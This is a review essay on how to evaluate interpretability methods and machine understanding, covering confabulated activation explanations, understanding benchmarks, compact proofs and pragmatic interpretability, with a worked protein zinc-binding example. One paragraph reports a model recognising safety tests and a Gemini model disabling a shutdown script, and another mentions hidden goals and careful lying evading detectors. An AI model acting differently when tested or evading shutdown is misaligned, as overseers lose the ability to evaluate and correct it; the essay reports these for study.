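Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored explanations of a model's activations separately for usefulness, support and writing. They used a second language model as the judge and limited what it was shown for each score. To measure usefulness, they gave the judge only the explanation and had it answer questions about the passage the first model had been reading, how the passage continued, and whether that model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Predicting the model's behaviour from the explanation is a simulatability test with a language model as the reader. To measure support, they also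 gave the judge the passage and had it check each claim in the explanation against it. For writing, the judge counted unclear, contradictory or repetitive statements.

A judge might do well on the usefulness test by guessing from the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore also gave it explanations of closely related passages with a different answer. An explanation of "Alice lent Bob a book" should help someone say who lent the book, and an explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book" should mislead them. If $y$ is the right answer, the score is

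$$\log\frac{p(y\mid \text{matching explanation})}{p(y\mid \text{mismatched explanation})}.$$

An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores zero.

Four autoencoders that Anthropic had released did well on one score and badly on another. From the explanations alone, the judge picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the passage or contradicted it. In one example, the passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then gave two other wrong names. A reader could still learn from it that the passage was about somebody's real name, which may be enough to recognise the true continuation.

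When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the explanations became more useful as reconstruction improved, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. They suggest this happens because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Training can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before.

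Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify "right". On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims and writing defects.

Lek and colleagues point out that the support score compares an explanation with the passage, not with the model's computation. If the model had misread the passage, a faithful description of its activations would score badly. The usefulness score also depends on the reader. A language model choosing among ten continuations can still pick the right one when the explanation gets a name wrong, but a person trying to find out what information the explained model has about Jonn Hart would be misled.

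### Two tests of scientific understanding

A person can predict a model well without learning anything about the phenomenon it was trained on, so scientists also need tests of whether someone understands the world better. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose one that would apply equally to people, models, and people who use models. They judge how well someone understands a phenomenon by whether they have enough information about it, can give consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can correctly infer what would happen in other circumstances. Each of these has its own kind of question, which the orbit of Mars can illustrate:

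| Question | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Access to information | How long is a year on Mars? |
| Why? | Building an explanation | Why is it longer than a year on Earth? |
| What if? | Using an explanation | How long would it be if the Sun were four times as heavy? |

Anyone can look up the first answer. Newton's version of Kepler's third law gives a time about half as long for the last answer, assuming Mars kept its average distance from the Sun.

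De Regt co-wrote the benchmark, which turns his criteria for when scientists understand a phenomenon into a way to measure how much someone understands it. A reviewer objected that answering what-if questions should be enough to show understanding. Barman and colleagues reply that this would give no credit to people who can explain a phenomenon but can't yet reason about changes to it. That is a fair reason to include why-questions. The case for counting what-questions towards a score for understanding is weaker, since an encyclopedia would contain most of the answers. What-questions seem more useful for finding out why someone failed the why- and what-if questions.

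Barman and colleagues argue that understanding is an ability, and that examiners should judge machines by their answers, as they judge students. Examiners pass physics students without inspecting their brains, and it isn't obvious why understanding should need the same mechanism in every system. Barman and colleagues accept that prompt wording and question order can affect the result. The score would therefore measure how a system performs in a particular test, not the system alone. According to the notes for de Regt's interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his colleagues have begun studying whether such a benchmark is possible.

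Krenn and colleagues ask instead how people would recognise that a machine had gained new understanding. They consider either of two conditions sufficient. The first, which closely follows de Regt and Dieks, is that the machine can recognise characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

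The test by Krenn and colleagues involves a human student, a human referee and a teacher, who may be a person or a machine. The teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to the student. The referee then questions the teacher and the student separately in various contexts. If the referee can't tell the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands. A textbook would fail because it can't answer the referee's questions.

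They believe that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to teach it, even if the idea is far beyond what experts know today. This is optimistic, since many people understand a subject well but teach it badly. AlphaZero's play also taught grandmasters something about chess that neither they nor the researchers could put into words, so a referee would have had no explanations to compare. But both conditions are only sufficient, so a machine that fails them might still understand.

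A teacher could also pass the test when it shouldn't, because the referee compares the teacher with the student instead of holding both to an outside standard. A machine could teach a neat but false theory to a diligent student, and their explanations would then match. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave truth aside, arguing that false theories can give real understanding. Not every false theory does, though, as the phlogiston theory shows. Krenn and colleagues also admit that the test won't be conclusive in every case.

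Another gap is that nobody tests the student beforehand, so an able student might already have understood the theory. Barman and colleagues think parts of their framework could give Krenn's test a quantitative measure of how much understanding the teacher passed on. The obvious way is to ask the student, before and after the lesson, why and what-if questions that experiments have already answered. For comparison, other students could spend the same time with an ordinary textbook. The same approach would work for an interpretability method. Biologists could study the features of a protein model for an afternoon, then predict the effects of mutations that a laboratory has already measured, without having seen the results.

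### Passing without understanding

A language model trained on every physics textbook can answer many why- and what-if questions from memory. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes an early warning involving the language model BERT, which did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument held that someone who stole a car at 17 should be allowed to vote, and the choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" helped give away the answers. When they changed the data to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

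BERT is very weak by today's standards, but the problem it illustrates remains. A test that works for people can fail for machines because it relies on assumptions about how people solve it. A student who answers an unfamiliar what-if question has probably reasoned it out, whereas a model may have seen something similar in training. Examiners can invent new questions, or imaginary worlds where a constant force produces a constant speed, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that could let a model answer without reasoning.

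*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares how often language models succeeded at two engineering tasks with how often they explained their choices correctly. In one, the models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, with measurements that showed little about why a setting worked. Their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, they tuned the training of a neural network with much more informative measurements, and their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks.

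There were only two tasks, and the total swing of 61 points has a wide 95% interval, from 33 to 91. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark of why-questions could overrate a model that can't act on its explanations, and that one scoring only predictions could overrate a model that can't explain them. Chacón Sartori would also require the explanation to guide the action. That is hard to establish from answers alone, since a model can write a correct explanation and then choose for other reasons, as the planted hints showed.

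*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) considers a chatbot that passes every test anyone could devise, and a functional definition under which it does understand. On this view, people who deny that it understands keep changing the standard. Researchers treated chess as a test of understanding for nearly 50 years, and dropped it once machines had mastered it. A critic can answer that dropping it was reasonable, because winning at chess turned out to require less than people had assumed. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could.

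A finite test can settle some of this dispute. The printed table of the oracle's answers would be too large to exist, so a system that keeps answering new and varied what-if questions correctly can't be looking them all up. It must have some general method, which is good evidence of understanding if understanding is an ability. People who think understanding also requires experience or a particular kind of mental model won't be persuaded, however many questions the system answers.

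People who disagree about whether an AI system understands a subject can still agree on how to test the person it taught. If a biologist can explain an enzyme she has not seen before and predict what a mutation will do to it, without using the AI, then she has learned something about enzymes.

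## Judging interpretability methods by what science needs

A biologist who learns from a model often starts from someone else's claim about how the model works, and that claim may be wrong. Suppose a team applies a sparse autoencoder to a protein model and finds a feature that is strongly active at one spot in each of 40 proteins. Databases list a zinc-binding site at that spot in 34 proteins and nothing there in the other six. The team concludes that the feature marks zinc-binding sites and that the six proteins probably have unrecorded ones.

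Before spending months on those six proteins, a biochemist would want to know whether the label also fits proteins the team did not look at. She might also ask whether the model relies on the feature or only contains it, and whether the feature finds sites that her usual software misses. More generally, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Other researchers have proposed more detailed standards for the quality of the explanation, the strength of the inference behind it, or its practical use.

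### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Before they compare explanations, they require each one to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. These conditions aren't enough to make an explanation good, because a complete trace of the network's arithmetic meets all of them.

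Accuracy is the probability $P(x\mid E)$ that an explanation $E$ gives to the observations $x$ its author used to make it. Fruitfulness is the same probability for observations the author did not have. A list of the 40 proteins would be perfectly accurate about those proteins but not fruitful, because it doesn't help predict a 41st.

An explanation unifies observations if it ties them together instead of accounting for each one separately. For observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one can measure this by

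$$\log_2\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}.$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this co-explanation when they compute it for actual data, and unification when they average it over the data one might observe. Suppose someone claims that a language model uses a single component to continue repeated phrases in both English and computer code. If we don't know whether the component works, we might give the model a 1/2 chance of success at each task, but the shared component means it will succeed at both or neither. The probability that it succeeds at both is then 1/2, whereas with two unrelated components it would be 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the co-explanation is 1 bit. Language models do seem to reuse components this way. For example, induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, appear to play a part in many tasks.

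An explanation can unify many facts and still be bad. Conspiracy theories tie together a very wide range of facts, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi think complexity is a main reason these theories are usually bad explanations.

Simplicity, which they prefer to measure in bits or program length instead of by counting entities, also enters their definition of being hard to vary. Such an explanation is at a local maximum of

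$$\log P(x\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. In other words, no small edit gains more accuracy than it costs in complexity. An explanation with a needless exception fails, because deleting the exception would make it simpler at almost no cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations that qualify. They also value appeals to general laws, such as a principle that holds for all networks of some kind.

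They then grade four methods by how well each takes these virtues into account. Clustering, the crudest of the four, sorts a model's inputs or activations into groups and treats every member of a group as if it were typical.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable predictions | No causal steps or general laws |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy, testable predictions | Only part of a causal account, can be ad hoc, no general laws |
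| Circuit analysis | Causal steps, accuracy, testable predictions | Little unification, no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Causal steps, accuracy, simplicity | Limited use of general laws |

Autoencoders can be ad hoc because some of their features hardly affect what the model does next, so the values of those features are almost arbitrary. Researchers can also keep adding features to improve the fit. Scoring an autoencoder by how many bits its description takes, rather than by how many features are active, gives them a reason to stop. People who study circuits usually explain one task at a time and rarely ask whether the circuits for related tasks share parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

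The grades describe what a method rewards, not whether its users get the right answer. They also rest on two researchers' judgement. The formulas look more objective, but they need a probability for every observation. A claim such as "This feature marks zinc-binding sites" gives no probabilities until someone decides how active the feature has to be and how often the rule may fail. Compact proofs avoid this problem by turning the explanation into a calculation.

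### Turning an explanation into a proof

If people understand how a model works, they should be able to prove that it works well without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all and compare. The method has four steps:

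1. Study the network and propose a mechanism.
2. Use the mechanism to write a program that calculates a number $b$ from the network's weights. Wherever the mechanism leaves something unexplained, the program assumes the worst.
3. Prove that, whatever the weights are, $b$ is never higher than the network's true accuracy.
4. Run the program on the actual weights. The theorem and the record of the run together prove that the network's accuracy is at least $b$.

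The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The bound is tight if $b$ is close to the true accuracy.

In this case the mechanism is simple. The network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets around 40 times as much as 47. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and tried 102 ways of proving their accuracy, including these three:

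| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. The shortest proof also uses the fact that the network gives more weight to larger numbers. The program can then treat all sufficiently small numbers alike by assuming that the most disruptive of them is present.

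The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, so none of the three is best overall. Better understanding should allow a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Several of their proofs replace the attention pattern with a simplified version, and these proofs gave tighter bounds for the networks that the simplification fitted better. Wu and colleagues later used such proofs to compare rival mechanisms for the permutation networks.

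The proofs also showed where understanding was missing. The researchers could shorten the part about copying only slightly, apparently because they did not know in enough detail how the network copies a number. But they concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps could be off by 10%, the final result could be 2.6 times too large ($1.1^{10}$), even though in practice the errors would largely cancel. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, a weak bound for a large model may be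 a poor measure of how well people understand it.

People also have to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate the proofs from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers but none for the whole model, because treating the features as independent causes large errors. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature could reduce these errors. With this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

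*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver, a program that checks a logical claim for a whole range of cases at once. Applying the solver directly worked for circuits in small models but failed at the size of GPT-2, so Somani had to modify the model and replace some of its attention heads with short readable programs. This may be a good way to build a trustworthy model, but it is less useful to a scientist who wants to know what an existing protein model has learned, because the rebuilt model may not have learned the same thing.

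A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give when the model's task is to find the largest of four numbers. For a protein model, one might prove something about how well it predicts hidden amino acids, but no calculation on its weights could prove that a feature corresponds to a real binding site.

### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues ask what conclusions each kind of evidence supports, and do not offer a score. They take many of their examples from neuroscience, where researchers have long faced the same difficulties in studying brains.

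Every conclusion depends on the method of measurement. For example, Yavuz's twelve neurons looked important under one intervention and almost irrelevant under another.

The choice of which unit to use in an explanation is also a hypothesis. A researcher who studies a model neuron by neuron will explain it in terms of neurons, even if the computation is organised in some other way. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists left out all the cells that individually responded to some aspect of a task, and could still read information about that aspect from the combined activity of the rest.

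Researchers can also find information that the system doesn't use. When a person looks at an object, researchers can tell its category from activity in many areas of the visual system, but only some of these areas predict how the person will categorise it.

An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden change had disrupted other regions, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Artificial neural networks can also compensate for damage, as later components sometimes make up for part of the loss when researchers switch off an attention head.

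A recent result on language models shows how hard it is to work out a component's role, even after finding that the component is important. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments. One set of experiments used prompts in which a person has a false belief. For example, James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. The model Pythia-1B had to say either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Switching off one attention head cut its accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off a few other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100%.

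Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for its own beliefs and for beliefs it attributes to others. But a model that repeated the city in the prompt would also get every question about James right and most questions about the facts wrong. The second group of heads might therefore just stop the model from repeating the prompt. Researchers could test this by mentioning Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes the final is there. If the damaged model still answers "Los Angeles", the heads probably have little to do with belief as such.

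Once researchers know what several components do, they need to know how those components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one.

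Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions, such as different models or stages of training. Studies of language models have found circuits whose algorithm stayed roughly the same as training continued and across model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. In such cases, the algorithm is a better unit of explanation than the individual attention heads. Researchers may then have to revise their original choice of what to study.

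These principles are useful for exposing overstated conclusions but less useful for deciding when to stop investigating, since someone can always propose another role for a component. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may answer only some of the questions.

### Judging by usefulness

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now works on problems where it can check its progress on today's models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that researchers easily fool themselves and need a proxy task, an objective task that stands in for a larger goal they cannot test directly.

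The team's best evidence is its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved their reconstruction scores, but could not say what the improvement was good for. It learned more by testing a practical prediction that, if an autoencoder's features are cleaner than raw activations, a classifier that uses a few of them should perform better on unfamiliar data. These classifiers mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing, but the team decided that this did not justify how much work the field was putting into them.

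Simpler methods have sometimes achieved more. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. In another case, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. A DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the network, and guessed that conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

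*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging explanations across the whole field by a similar standard, what they enable people to do, but still treats purely exploratory work as valuable.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether we need interpretability in many of the cases where people demand it. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method achieves it. People also usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as making sure that a model does not discriminate. If they can check for discrimination directly, insisting on interpretability confuses one possible solution with the problem itself. An account of the model's computation may not give them what they want either. Krishnan compares it to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks you to justify an answer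 (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper).

Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Her argument seems right about much of the scientific work on models. A chemist who wants to know whether a predicted molecule is stable can make it and see. But the argument is weaker when the model's internals are the only source of an idea, or when scientists want to know why a method works to predict where it will fail.

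The second of these reasons is central to the case for ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks fully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to an MRI scan that would completely reveal a model's inner workings. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares shallow methods with fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs. The fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working, whereas someone who understands the program has a better idea of which changes will break it. Such understanding is also more likely to carry over to future models.

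The essay argues that the ambitious project does have ways to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer approach explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and tests the circuits somewhat more strictly. The comparison favours the newer approach because its models are trained from scratch to have few connections, as the essay partly admits. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures the author can think of.

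A commenter on the essay thinks full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter also sees little reason to call the project ambitious if it aims only to be more reliable than other methods. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda also thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to such doubts that biologists are not discouraged, even though they study systems far less accessible than neural networks, which people built and can inspect completely.

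Biologists have learned a great deal about cells without understanding them completely. That supports continued research into how networks work, but it doesn't show that anyone will reach the complete understanding the commenter doubts.

A more serious problem for the pragmatic side is that the choice of task can decide which research survives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model. The work that performs best on the task wins, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns that researchers can claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about whether their findings generalise. The DeepMind team accepts the danger. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes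 "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and be useless against a model that lies more carefully.

Another critic of the pragmatic essay observes that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. It suggests exploring for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the insight makes a difference.

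Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability are closer than their names suggest, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs. For a scientist, a good practical test would be whether an explanation leads to correct predictions about the world that she couldn't easily have made otherwise.

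### The possible zinc-binding sites

To judge the zinc claim as an explanation, the team first needs a definite rule, for example that zinc binds wherever the feature exceeds a certain activity. It can then test the rule on 200 new proteins for which chemists already know the answer. Suppose the rule is wrong about 20 of them, five of which are membrane proteins. Adding "except in membrane proteins" would reduce the errors to 15 and shorten the shortest possible list of corrections from about 94 bits to 77. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it isn't worth adding, because it saves only 17.

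The error count is a plain measurement, and the rest of the calculation follows once people agree on a language for writing the rule. A biochemist still has to judge whether the rule unifies anything. It would if it fitted what she knows about zinc chemistry, such as the fact that proteins often bind zinc through the amino acids cysteine and histidine.

The inference needs different experiments. The team could hide a cysteine at one of the sites and have the model predict it. Suppose the model gives cysteine a 60% probability, and suppressing the feature lowers it to 20%, while suppressing other features of similar strength changes it by only one percentage point. The model evidently uses the feature. But cysteines also bond with each other, so the feature might mark any cysteines that are close together.

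A biochemist can suggest cases that separate the two explanations. Some proteins have neighbouring cysteines that bind no zinc, and others bind zinc with histidines alone. If the feature responds to the first group but not the second, the team has mislabelled it. The test gives numerical results, but proposing the right rival explanation takes knowledge of proteins. The team should also retrain the autoencoder, compare the result with one from a network with random weights, and look for a similar feature in another protein model.

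For the practical test, the team could use the feature and the biochemist's usual software to predict 20 sites each in proteins that neither has been fitted to. If 13 of the software's predictions and 12 of the feature's are right, the software is slightly more accurate. But if seven of the feature's 12 are sites that the software did not predict, she might well want to use both. How useful those seven are depends on what she is looking for. Biologists have usually studied proteins with known sites a good deal, so she also has to judge whether these proteins are like the ones she wants to explore.

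Krishnan might tell the biochemist to skip most of this and measure whether the six proteins bind zinc, which is good advice if the measurement is cheap. Suppose four of them do. The strength of this evidence for the feature depends on how often comparable proteins bind zinc. If one in ten does, four or more of the six would bind it by chance only about 1 time in 800. But if the six proteins are all rich in cysteine, and half of all such proteins bind zinc, four or more would do so by chance about a third of the time. The biochemist would then have four new zinc-binding proteins, but little reason to think the feature finds them better than counting cysteines does.
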